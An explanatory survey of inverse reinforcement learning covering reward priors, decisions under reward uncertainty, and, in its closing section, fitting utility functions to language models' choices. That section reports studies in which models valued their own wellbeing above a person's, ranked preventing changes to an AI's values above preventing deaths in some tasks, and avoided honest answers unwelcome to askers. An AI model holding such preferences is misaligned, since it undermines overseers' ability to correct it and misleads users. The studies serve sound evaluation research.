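### Dungeons with linked rewards

In the earliest comparison, from 2007, Ramachandran and Amir simulated adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact, and neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

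Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with an Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum is over pairs of neighbouring states and the second is over all states. If J is negative, reward functions are more probable when neighbouring states have rewards of the same sign. H makes high or low rewards more probable in every state.

They filled the dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and tried the Ising, uniform and Gaussian priors on games with 10 to 1,000 states. The Ising prior gave significantly more accurate estimates of the rewards than the other two.

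A uniform prior performed well in one experiment in the same paper. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems, again with 10 to 1,000 states, and simulated two imperfect agents. One stopped learning shortly before it found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method recovered the rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 and produced better policies.

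However, the true reward of each state in these problems was drawn independently from a Gaussian, so the uniform prior missed no links between states. The method was also compared with an older algorithm, not with a version of itself that used an informed prior. Besides favouring rewards near zero, the older algorithm returns the single most probable reward function instead of an average, so the experiment changed more than the prior.

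### Learning about a room the agent never enters

A small example shows why links between states help. Suppose an explorer repeatedly chooses between a room with a gold chest and a room with a snake, and entering either ends the game. A third room, with a silver chest, is locked. The explorer picks the gold room 88 per cent of the time, so we infer that its reward is 2 higher than the snake room's.

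If our prior for each room is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, we divide the difference in reward equally between the gold and snake rooms, as we did for the two roads. This gives 1 for the gold room and −1 for the snake room. The silver room keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1, and watching a thousand more choices wouldn't change that.

Now suppose we expect the two chest rooms to be alike, and give their rewards a correlation of 0.8. Writing r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the gold, snake and silver rooms, the standard formula for Gaussian variables gives

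E[r₃ | r₁ − r₂ = 2] = 2 × Cov(r₃, r₁ − r₂) / Var(r₁ − r₂) = 2 × 0.8/2 = 0.8.

The variance for the silver room falls to 0.68. If someone unlocks that room and offers the explorer a choice between it and an exit worth 0.5, we would now bet that the explorer picks the silver room, whereas with the independent prior we would bet on the exit.

Even with an independent prior, evidence about one state can affect our estimate for another through the dynamics. Suppose the gold room always leads to the silver room, and the discount factor is 0.9. The explorer's choices now imply that r₁ + 0.9r₃ − r₂ = 2, and the independent prior gives estimates of 0.71 for gold, −0.71 for the snake and 0.64 for silver. The silver room gets some of the credit because the explorer's choice leads there. But if a state plays no part in the choices we observe, our beliefs about it don't change.

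*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), which is about preparing agents for tasks they have not yet seen, describes both kinds of prior. Its "white noise" prior treats every state's reward as independent, and the paper calls this "very agnostic". Its Dirichlet prior has a log probability of

−½ × (the average of (r(s) − r(s′))² + α × the average of r(s)²),

plus a constant, where s and s′ are related states. The first term makes a reward function less probable when related states have different rewards. Expanding the square produces a product r(s)r(s′), which is also what links neighbours in the Ising prior. Coarse graining used a similar assumption for neighbouring sources in the brain.

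### Linking states by their features

Two stretches of motorway may be alike even if they are a hundred miles apart, so it often makes sense to link the rewards of states that have similar features. A Gaussian process does this by treating the rewards of any set of states as jointly Gaussian and using a function called a kernel to calculate how strongly each pair is linked.

Two groups applied Gaussian processes to IRL in 2011. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used the kernel

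k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ Λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

where x and x′ are the features of two states, β sets the overall scale and Λᵢ is the importance of feature i. If two states differ by 1 in a feature with importance 0.45 and match in the others, their rewards have a correlation of 0.8, like the two chest rooms. A feature with zero importance has no effect. The method learns the importances from the demonstrations, so the analyst has to supply a list of features but needn't know which ones matter.

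Levine and colleagues tested the Gaussian process method on grids of coloured objects, where only two colours affected the reward. They trained it on one grid and tested it on ten others with the objects in new places. Its inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those of two earlier methods, and adding irrelevant colours reduced its accuracy less. In a driving simulator, people demonstrated driving fast but slowing down near police cars. The Gaussian process learned to penalise speeding near police, which the earlier methods did not capture accurately. Part of the improvement probably came from the flexible form of the reward. One of the earlier methods could only add up the separate effects of features, so it could not represent a reward for speed that depended on whether police were near.

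In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling tested reward predictions for states they had not observed. They simulated a car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and has to roll back and forth to build up speed. They divided its positions and speeds into 120 states, observed the driver's choices in only 60, and used the Gaussian process to predict the rewards in the rest. A learner using these rewards escaped the valley about as quickly as one using the true rewards.

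They also compared their Gaussian process method with Ng and Russell's on 1,000 new grid problems. Theirs led the learner to the right goal more often, especially when there were few demonstrations. When given the complete policy, both methods found rewards that reproduced it exactly, as did a third method with an ordinary Gaussian prior. But on a 30-by-30 grid, finding the best policy took 75 seconds with Ng and Russell's rewards, 64 with those from the ordinary Gaussian prior and 35 with those from the Gaussian process.

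### Learning the prior from other tasks

If we don't know which states are alike, we may be able to learn this from earlier tasks. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 1,004 simulated household tasks to find a starting point from which a few small adjustments would produce a good reward function for a new task. Limiting the size of the adjustments works roughly like a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point.

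They then gave the network five demonstrations of each new task. Some tasks were to reach a place or object, and others were to pick something up and carry it elsewhere. The table shows how often the resulting policy succeeded in houses used in training.

| Starting point | Pick up and carry | Navigate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for quick adjustment | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Random | 42.4% | 87.9% |
| Trained for average performance | 37.3% | 83.7% |

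The order was the same in houses the network had never seen. Both trained networks learned from the same tasks, yet choosing the starting point that did best on average (last row) produced worse results than starting at random. Relevant experience therefore does not guarantee a good prior.

In a second set of tasks, the network learned rewards from images of maps. When it started from random values, it did much worse with only a few demonstrations but caught up after 20 or more. A random starting point is the closest thing to an uninformed prior in this experiment, but it is not a maximum-entropy prior over rewards, because a neural network is biased towards some reward functions.

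Later methods also relied on experience from related tasks. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) inferred rewards for a new task from a single demonstration, provided the task was structured like earlier ones. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) needed fewer than 100 trajectories when the learner had experience of pursuing other goals.

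### Assuming that rewards have a simple structure

In their 2025 work on rewards that vary over time, Shehab and colleagues assume either that the reward rarely changes or that a few features are enough to describe it at every moment.

Assuming that the reward stays the same from day to day can help distinguish between rewards that would otherwise explain the behaviour equally well. With 10 states and 3 actions, two days of behaviour give 60 equations. There are 80 unknowns if the reward can change between days (60 rewards and 20 long-run values), but only 50 if it stays the same (30 rewards and 20 long-run values).

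To see what we learn from the extra equations, suppose the retiree will sell both homes after two more days, and his rewards stay the same until then. On the last day he has no reason to care where he will wake up next, so his choices reveal the immediate reward for travelling compared with staying. On the day before, he also cares where he will start the last day, so any difference between his choices on the two days reveals which home he would rather start from. We can then work out all his rewards apart from a constant added to every one.

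Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end. It extends each period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, then begins another period. The true reward may therefore have changed more often than the result shows. If several reward functions fit a period, the algorithm picks one.

For the second assumption, they put the rewards at each moment in a column of a table. The number of features needed is the table's rank, meaning the fewest columns from which we can build all the others by adding and rescaling. The rank is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise the nuclear norm, a related quantity that is much easier to work with.

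They tested the first method on a 5-by-5 grid where the reward changed five times in 50 steps. It found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories, but on average only 3.5 from 1 million trajectories and 1.1 from 200,000. With too little data, the method therefore makes the agent's values look more stable than they are.

For the second method, the agent valued two places, home and a water source, by amounts that drifted over time. The researchers inferred the reward in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in two new grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares where the agent usually stayed put whatever action it chose. The table gives the log probability of the agent's true behaviour in each new grid, so numbers closer to zero are better.

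| Basis for the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, one constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Earlier method for drifting rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The method with few features predicted almost as well as the true reward. Maximum-entropy IRL was given the true features but assumed that the reward never changed. Its predictions were worse than copying the old policy in both grids, so an informed assumption can hurt predictions when it is wrong. The earlier method correctly assumed that the reward drifted, but it was given far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many. None of the competing methods used a broad prior over rewards, so the experiment shows that the right structure helps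 but not how well a least-informative prior would have done.

### Priors in recent Bayesian studies

Recent Bayesian studies rarely test one prior against another. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) used an independent Gaussian prior on 100 random grids, and its 90 per cent ranges contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time. The true rewards came from the same Gaussian, so this is good evidence for the method of calculation but not for the prior.

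For larger problems they switched to Gaussian processes and added more knowledge. They set the spread of the prior to 50 for a spacecraft-landing game and to 1 for a driving game, to roughly match the size of each game's rewards. For the video game Pong, their kernel compared screens patch by patch and gave equal weight to motion. They varied how rational they assumed the expert to be, but did not try the independent prior on these games, so we can't tell how much the kernels helped.

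*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies rewards that depend on past events as well as the current state. The researchers started with a uniform prior, but found a prior favouring simple reward functions, which give no reward for most events, more useful. Lazzati and Metelli compared their policy-neutral priors with copied behaviour, but not with an informed prior.

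A language model can also supply the knowledge. In *Masked IRL* (2025), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues taught a robot arm to deliver a mug according to a person's wishes. Nineteen numbers described the scene, including the positions of a table, a laptop and the person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model listed which numbers mattered. The method then penalised any reward function that changed when one of the other numbers changed. It performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data. Because the method penalises the use of those other numbers instead of deleting them, strong evidence from the demonstrations can overrule a mistake by the language model.

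*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) did vary its prior. Its method sorts demonstrations by several experts into groups with different rewards, using a prior over the number of groups. The method sorted demonstrations from two kinds of expert perfectly. With three kinds, it found the right number of groups but put many demonstrations in the wrong one, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Trying four settings of the prior did not improve the score, which suggests that the demonstrations themselves were too hard to tell apart.

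### When the informed prior is wrong

The best argument for a broad prior is that a confident prior may rule out the truth. If a reward function starts with a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the agent does. But one that starts at one in a million becomes the most probable after nine observations if each observation favours it over its rivals by a factor of five.

*HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a misleading prior. A person steers a small robotic blimp towards one of several goals by pushing it or giving commands such as "go left", and the robot has to work out which goal the person has in mind. The researchers ran 40 trials with each of three priors. The robot needed an average of 1.45 pushes or commands when the prior favoured the right goal. When the prior favoured a wrong goal, it needed 1.88, about the same as with a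 uniform prior.

Two features of the experiment made the bad prior fairly harmless. First, the prior left some probability on the right goal. The robot keeps a large collection of guesses, each tied to one goal from the start, so a goal that begins with no guesses can never gain any. Second, the robot can use pushes and commands to tell the goals apart. By contrast, observing more mornings would never distinguish the toll-hater from the river-lover, so a bad prior about those two would do lasting damage. There seems to be no equally direct test of a wrong informed prior over whole reward functions.

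Skalse and Abate describe a guarantee that an informed assumption can give. Suppose there is a 95 per cent probability that the true reward function is sparse, meaning zero in most states, and the algorithm returns a sparse reward function whenever one fits the observed behaviour. If the assumed model of behaviour is accurate enough for all sparse reward functions, the inferred reward function will be right for practical purposes with probability at least 95 per cent. This guarantee depends on whether we have good grounds to expect sparsity.

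We can use the three rooms to calculate how much error a wrong link causes. Suppose we estimate the silver room's reward in many dungeons of this kind. The table shows the average squared error for three priors, depending on how the two chest rooms are actually related.

| Prior | True correlation 0.8 | True correlation 0 | True correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
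| Correlation of 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| Equal weight on both | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.40 |

The linked prior does better than the independent one whenever the true correlation is above 0.4, half the correlation built into it. We can therefore overstate a real link considerably and still gain, but we lose if there is no link, and lose badly if silver chests are usually traps. Giving the two priors equal weight keeps three-quarters of the possible gain and, if the rooms are unrelated, loses only a quarter as much as the linked prior alone.

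A prior can also be broad without treating rewards as independent. The linked prior still gives each room's reward a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it rules out no more values for any single room than the independent prior does. But the link lowers the prior's joint entropy by 0.51, so an observer who knows only the means and variances and maximises entropy will choose the independent prior.

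## What should a system do with a wide distribution over rewards?

If a system maximises expected reward and will learn nothing more about the reward function, its choice of action depends only on the average of its inferred distribution over reward functions. A wide distribution and a narrow one with the same average therefore lead to the same action.

### Why only the average matters

Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007. Recall that the long-run values of the states under a fixed policy are (I − γT)⁻¹R, where R lists the rewards and T the policy's transition probabilities. The table (I − γT)⁻¹ does not depend on the rewards, so the value in any state is w·R, where w is a row of that table. Its expected value is

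E[w·R] = w·E[R].

The right-hand side is the value the policy would have if the rewards were E[R]. So the best policy for the average reward function also has the highest expected value under the distribution. It also has the smallest expected loss, because the loss is V*(R) − w·R and the best achievable value, V*(R), does not depend on the policy we choose. Lazzati and Metelli show that the result still holds when the policy has to keep some cost within a budget.

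The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so the average rewards are enough to compute its expected value. They are not generally enough to predict choices, which depend on rewards nonlinearly.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for several ways of combining the losses from different starting states, but their argument only works if we add the losses. The theorem can fail if we take the largest loss instead. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. In one state, action A loses 1 under the second reward function and action B loses 1.1 under the first. In another state, C loses 1 under the first and D loses 1.1 under the second. Each action loses nothing under the other reward function. The average reward favours A and C, and the larger of their losses is 1 under either reward function. With A and D, the larger loss is 0 under the first and 1.1 under the second, which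 averages 0.55.

A broad prior does not make a system that adds up losses more careful. If a maximum-entropy prior is centred on zero and no observations are relevant to an option, the system treats that option exactly as if it were certainly worth zero.

Averaging rewards also requires a common scale. Suppose the toll is gone, and a self-driving car has to choose a road for a commuter who is equally likely to be the toll-hater or the river-lover. The motorway is worth −2 to both, and the back road is worth −3 to the toll-hater and 0 to the river-lover. The averages are −2 and −1.5, so the car takes the back road. If we multiply the toll-hater's rewards by ten, the averages become −11 and −15, and the car takes the motorway. A toll-hater who never makes mistakes would behave the same way with either set of rewards, so the observer has to set the scale by convention.

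### When it pays to ask

The spread of the distribution matters if the system can learn more before it acts. Suppose an untried option is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, and a known option is worth 1. The untried option averages 0, so a system that has to act now takes the known one and gets 1. If it can first ask which value is right, at a cost of 1, it will take the untried option half the time and the known option otherwise:

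½ × 10 + ½ × 1 − 1 = 4.5.

If the untried option were worth +2 or −2 instead, its average would still be 0, but asking would give only 0.5, so the system should take the known option without asking. If asking lowers the reward by 1, it is worthwhile when the two possible values are more than 3 from zero. Two priors with the same average can therefore lead to different actions, and someone who chooses a wide prior merely to seem neutral will get a system that asks many questions.

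Asking a question can also settle a disagreement between priors that observation would not settle. An observer who gives even odds to the toll-hater and the river-lover takes the back road, for an average of −1.5. Another, who thinks the toll-hater is three times as likely, takes the motorway, for −2. If they could find out which commuter they were serving, the first would expect −1 and the second −1.5. Both gain 0.5 from the answer, so both should ask if asking lowers the reward by less than that. Once they have the answer, they will choose the same road.

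The entropy of the distribution is a poor guide to whether a question is worth asking. If the untried option is worth either −5 or −10, with equal probability, the answer removes 0.69 nats of entropy, as it did for +10 and −10. But the known option is better in both cases, so the answer wouldn't change which option the system should choose.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into language-model assistants. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and weights each one. It simulates the user's likely answers to a possible question, estimates how good its best action would be after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for taking the user's time. It asks the question only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

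On ambiguous factual questions, a version that chose questions by how much entropy they would remove was about as accurate but asked more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that when simulated users became able to correct wrong answers, only their method reduced the total number of questions and corrections. When corrections are possible, acting is also a way to find out what someone wants. If our system could try the unknown option and reverse a bad result for a penalty of 1, trying it would be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (1 − 1) = 5, more than the 4.5 from asking.

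In simulated cooking tasks where the user had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk, the method satisfied about 50 per cent of new users' preferences. It did roughly as well as an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. When the assistant also saw examples of other users' preferences, the figure rose to 56 per cent, so knowing what people usually want helped even when the assistant could ask. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent. Language models simulated the users in all these tests. The method also considers only one question at a time, so it can miss cases where two questions are useful together.

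Robots can use a similar rule to decide when they need another demonstration. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot samples reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far. For each state, it calculates how much its current policy might lose under each sampled reward function, and takes a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th. It asks the person what to do in the state where this value is largest, and stops asking when the value is below a chosen limit in every state. In one example, the robot could not avoid squares of a certain colour from some starting points, so it had no reason to ask about them. An older method, which asks where the best action is most uncertain, still asked about them.

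### Caution about the unfamiliar

Now suppose the known option is worth −1 instead of 1, while the untried one is still worth +10 or −10. The table compares three ways of judging each action. The loss in the last row is how much less the system gets than it could have if it had known the untried option's value from the start.

| | Untried option | Known option | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | −1 | 3.5 |
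| Lowest possible reward | −10 | −1 | −2 |
| Largest possible loss | 9 | 11 | 1 |

If it has to act now, a system that maximises average reward takes the untried option, and one that maximises the lowest possible reward takes the known option. The second system also doesn't ask, even when it can, because in its worst case the untried option is bad and it would have avoided that option anyway, so asking only lowers its reward. A system that minimises its largest possible loss does ask, because it also counts missing the +10 as a loss.

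*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to use this kind of caution. In its setup, a designer writes a reward function for a robot and forgets something important. The robot treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, and takes into account the environment the designer had in mind while writing it.

Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and let φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows them in the training environment. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, so if the true weights are w,

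P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where β measures the designer's skill and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have written. Bayes' rule multiplies this by a prior P(w). The method leaves the choice of prior open, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it must give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

Suppose the training environment has no lava. Every possible robot then has a lava count of zero, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). Every value of the weight therefore gives the same likelihood, which is another tie. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, reading the designer's reward function doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

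Suppose those beliefs make lava equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 a square, and the robot can either cross one square of lava or take a detour that lowers its reward by 0.2. Lava is worth zero on average, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses it. To avoid this problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample weights from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. In the worst case, crossing the lava lowers the reward by 1 and the detour lowers it by only 0.2, so the robot takes the detour.

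They tested this on small grids. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. In the simplest test, the robot could recognise each kind of terrain. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. In the hardest tests, no feature identified lava, and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square. The designer's reward function used either these measurements directly or the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target.

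The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the designer's reward function literally. It did nearly as well with raw measurements as when it could recognise lava. The classifier made the task much harder for both robots, partly because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. The literal robot used neither the inference nor the caution, so the comparison does not show how much each helped the cautious robot avoid lava.

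The main weakness is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including, in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a giant pot of gold. They expected that solving this would depend mainly on asking the designer. A better prior could also help. If we know strange terrain is usually harmful, the average weight on lava is already negative, and a robot that maximises average reward will avoid it without any special caution.

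### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Worst-case planning is one of several rules for acting when many rewards fit the observed behaviour. The two-road commuter can be used again to compare them. Under the earlier assumptions about driving time, tolls and rivers, the value the commuter places on a mile of river, v, lies between 0 and 1. Without the toll, the motorway is worth −2 and the back road −3 + 3v, so the back road is better if v is above one third.

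| What the rule compares | Back road | Motorway | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible loss | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Average loss, if all values of v are equally likely | 0.17 | 0.67 | Back road |
| Largest possible loss | 1 | 2 | Back road |
| Lowest possible reward | −3 | −2 | Motorway |

Most existing methods pick one reward function that fits the observed behaviour and plan as if it were true. This is a best-case rule, because it works well if the chosen reward is right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the choice is usually arbitrary and that the method doesn't estimate how much we might lose if the chosen reward is wrong. For our commuter, each road is best under some reward that fits, so the rule permits either road.

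They propose minimising the largest possible loss. Always taking the back road limits the loss to 1, and taking it with probability 2/3 limits the average loss to 2/3. They call the smallest achievable limit, here 2/3, the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. If it is too high, we need more evidence before letting the system act. The same observations can be informative enough for one task but not for another. For example, while the toll remains, every reward that fits the observations favours the back road by 2, so the uninformativeness is zero.

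This rule needs limits on what the rewards can be, though not a probability for each one. If some people dislike rivers and v can be as low as −1, taking the back road could lose 4, and the rule switches to the motorway. Without limits, every choice could have an infinite loss. In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli say the rule can also be too conservative and hard to compute, so they average instead. But averaging needs a prior. With three-to-one odds on the toll-hater, the average loss is 0.75 for the back road and 0.5 for the motorway, so averaging also switches.

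Another problem with maximising the lowest possible reward is that the answer depends on where we put zero. If we measure rewards relative to the back road, the back road is always worth 0 and the motorway is worth between −2 and 1. The rule now selects the back road, although no preference has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this and tried several reference points. The average features of the training environment worked best. Rules based on losses avoid the problem because they use only differences between options.

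The worst case may also be very unlikely. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), rewards are weighted sums of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. The worst reward function puts all its weight on the feature for which the system's behaviour differs most from the demonstrator's, however implausible that is. Brown and Niekum instead report a loss that the system will exceed with, say, only 5 per cent probability. If all values of v are equally likely, this loss is 0.85 for the back road and 1.85 for the motorway. But it depends on the prior, which was uniform in their experiments.

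Bajgar and colleagues measured how much caution helps in their 100 random grids. They compared a policy that maximised the average return over the posterior with a cautious one that maximised the average over the worst 10 per cent of cases. They scored returns so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under the true reward. With their own approximate method, the cautious policy scored 66.9 and the averaging policy 70.8. Caution raised the score in the worst 10 per cent of cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. With a slower method that samples from the exact posterior, caution raised the score in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1 and made almost no difference under the true reward. Averaging should do well in these grids, because the true rewards came from the prior.

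### Evidence from the state of the world

Sometimes a system can find more evidence without asking anyone. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually arranged an environment to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If there is an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room, its owner has probably been walking around it.

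Suppose Alice can walk through the vase or take a detour that costs 1. We think she is equally likely to gain 5 from breaking it, not to care, or to lose 5. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises average reward would break the vase to avoid the detour. But if Alice has crossed the room once and the vase is intact, she must have taken the detour, which has probability 0.002, 0.27 or 0.98 under the three possibilities. Bayes' rule lowers the average value of breaking the vase from 0 to −3.9, so the robot now takes the detour without any worst-case planning.

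The full method accounts for every way Alice might have behaved before the robot arrived, assuming she was soft-optimal. It uses a Gaussian prior on the reward weights and finds the weights that best explain the present state. It then adds the inferred reward to the one the robot was given. Shah and colleagues compared it with two methods for avoiding side effects. One penalises any change to the environment's features, and the other penalises actions that make other states harder to reach.

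| Test | Inferring Alice's reward | Penalising change | Penalising lost options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near Alice's route | Success | Success | Success |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Success | Failure | Success |
| Pick apples after seeing some in a basket | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Use a battery to keep the train running | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Failure | Success | Success |

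The method failed in the last test because Alice would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it. It succeeded when the robot was not told where she had started and treated every starting state as equally likely. Some of the possible routes then passed the vase, so finding it intact was evidence that she cared. The uniform prior that helped here was over starting states rather than reward functions.

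The remaining ties still caused mistakes. In the battery test, one battery was missing and the train was running, and the robot inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The method also relied on knowing how the environment works and roughly how long Alice had been there. If she had picked two apples and the robot greatly overestimated how long she had been there, it concluded that she did not care much about apples. Some things people value are also not the result of anyone's choices. For example, a robot using this method would not infer that we want oxygen in the atmosphere, because nobody chose to put it there.

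## Can these methods reveal the values of an AI system?

So far, we have mostly wanted to infer people's values. We can also apply these methods to a language model, a program trained to produce text, by treating its answers as the observed choices. The inferred reward functions predict the model's answers to similar questions well. They predict less reliably what the model will do in a different setting, which is usually what we want to know.

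### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The model had to answer A or B to indicate which it would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. Each outcome x has a Gaussian utility with mean μₓ and variance sₓ², so the probability of choosing x over y is

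P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(sₓ² + sᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model picks the first with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. This is similar to the Boltzmann-rational rule, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise.

Adding 5 to both means or doubling both the means and the standard deviations leaves the probability at 0.84, so the analyst again has to choose a zero and a unit by convention.

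The order of the options can also change a model's choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by giving the same letter in both orders. They average over the two orders, which counts such answers as an even split, and found that this made the utilities fit much better.

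But averaging can hide a real preference. Suppose a model follows the logistic rule σ(Δ) from earlier, with a preference of 1 unit for x and a bias of 5 units towards whichever option is labelled A. It picks x 99.8 per cent of the time when x is labelled A and 1.8 per cent when the other option is. The average is 51 per cent, although the model would pick x 73 per cent of the time without the bias.

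Larger models had more coherent preferences. For the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1 per cent. A single set of utilities also predicted more of their remaining choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

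Some of the inferred values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These exchange rates don't depend on the zero or the unit, because they only require two utilities to be equal. However, the logarithm magnifies small differences in b. If a is 0.5 for two countries and b differs by 1.15, the exchange rate is exp(1.15/0.5), or about 10. If b differs by 0.8 instead, the rate is only about 5.

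### Do the preferences carry over to other settings?

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with different phrasing, punctuation and labels, and after long extracts from software projects. The utilities hardly changed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found larger shifts when they changed the model's task. They asked five models the same questions as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task.

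The overall order of the 50 outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other tasks. In a separate test, Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to compare countries. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons between rankings, and rewording the question did so in 10 per cent.

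They also report that the ratio of two outcomes' utilities was typically 2.47 times as high in the task with the highest ratio as in the task with the lowest. This figure is harder to interpret, because they set the utility of "no change" to zero in every task. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 2, a ratio of 1.5. If "no change" is 1 unit more attractive in a new task, resetting its utility to zero lowers the other two utilities to 2 and 1. The ratio rises to 2, although the choice between the two outcomes is the same as before.

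A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what a Reddit user would prefer, so different answers need not mean different values. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether they do. Either way, someone who measured the model's utilities without a task would make some wrong predictions about the essay.

Preferences between outcomes may also have little effect on how well a model does its tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer chose the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51 per cent of the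 time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better work, since their work won 77 per cent of comparisons when they were told directly to make an effort. Perhaps they didn't treat the sponsor's offer as real, or perhaps their utilities guide choices but not effort. To predict one kind of behaviour from utilities inferred from another, we need to know how the model turns values into each. We have already seen that choices alone cannot separate a model's values from the rule that turns them into choices.

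*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made choices more consequential by requiring 20 models to start work on the task they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models were more coherent. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's bias towards A or B separately, which avoids the problem with averaging. They also added an L2 penalty, which prevents an option that always wins from getting an infinite score.

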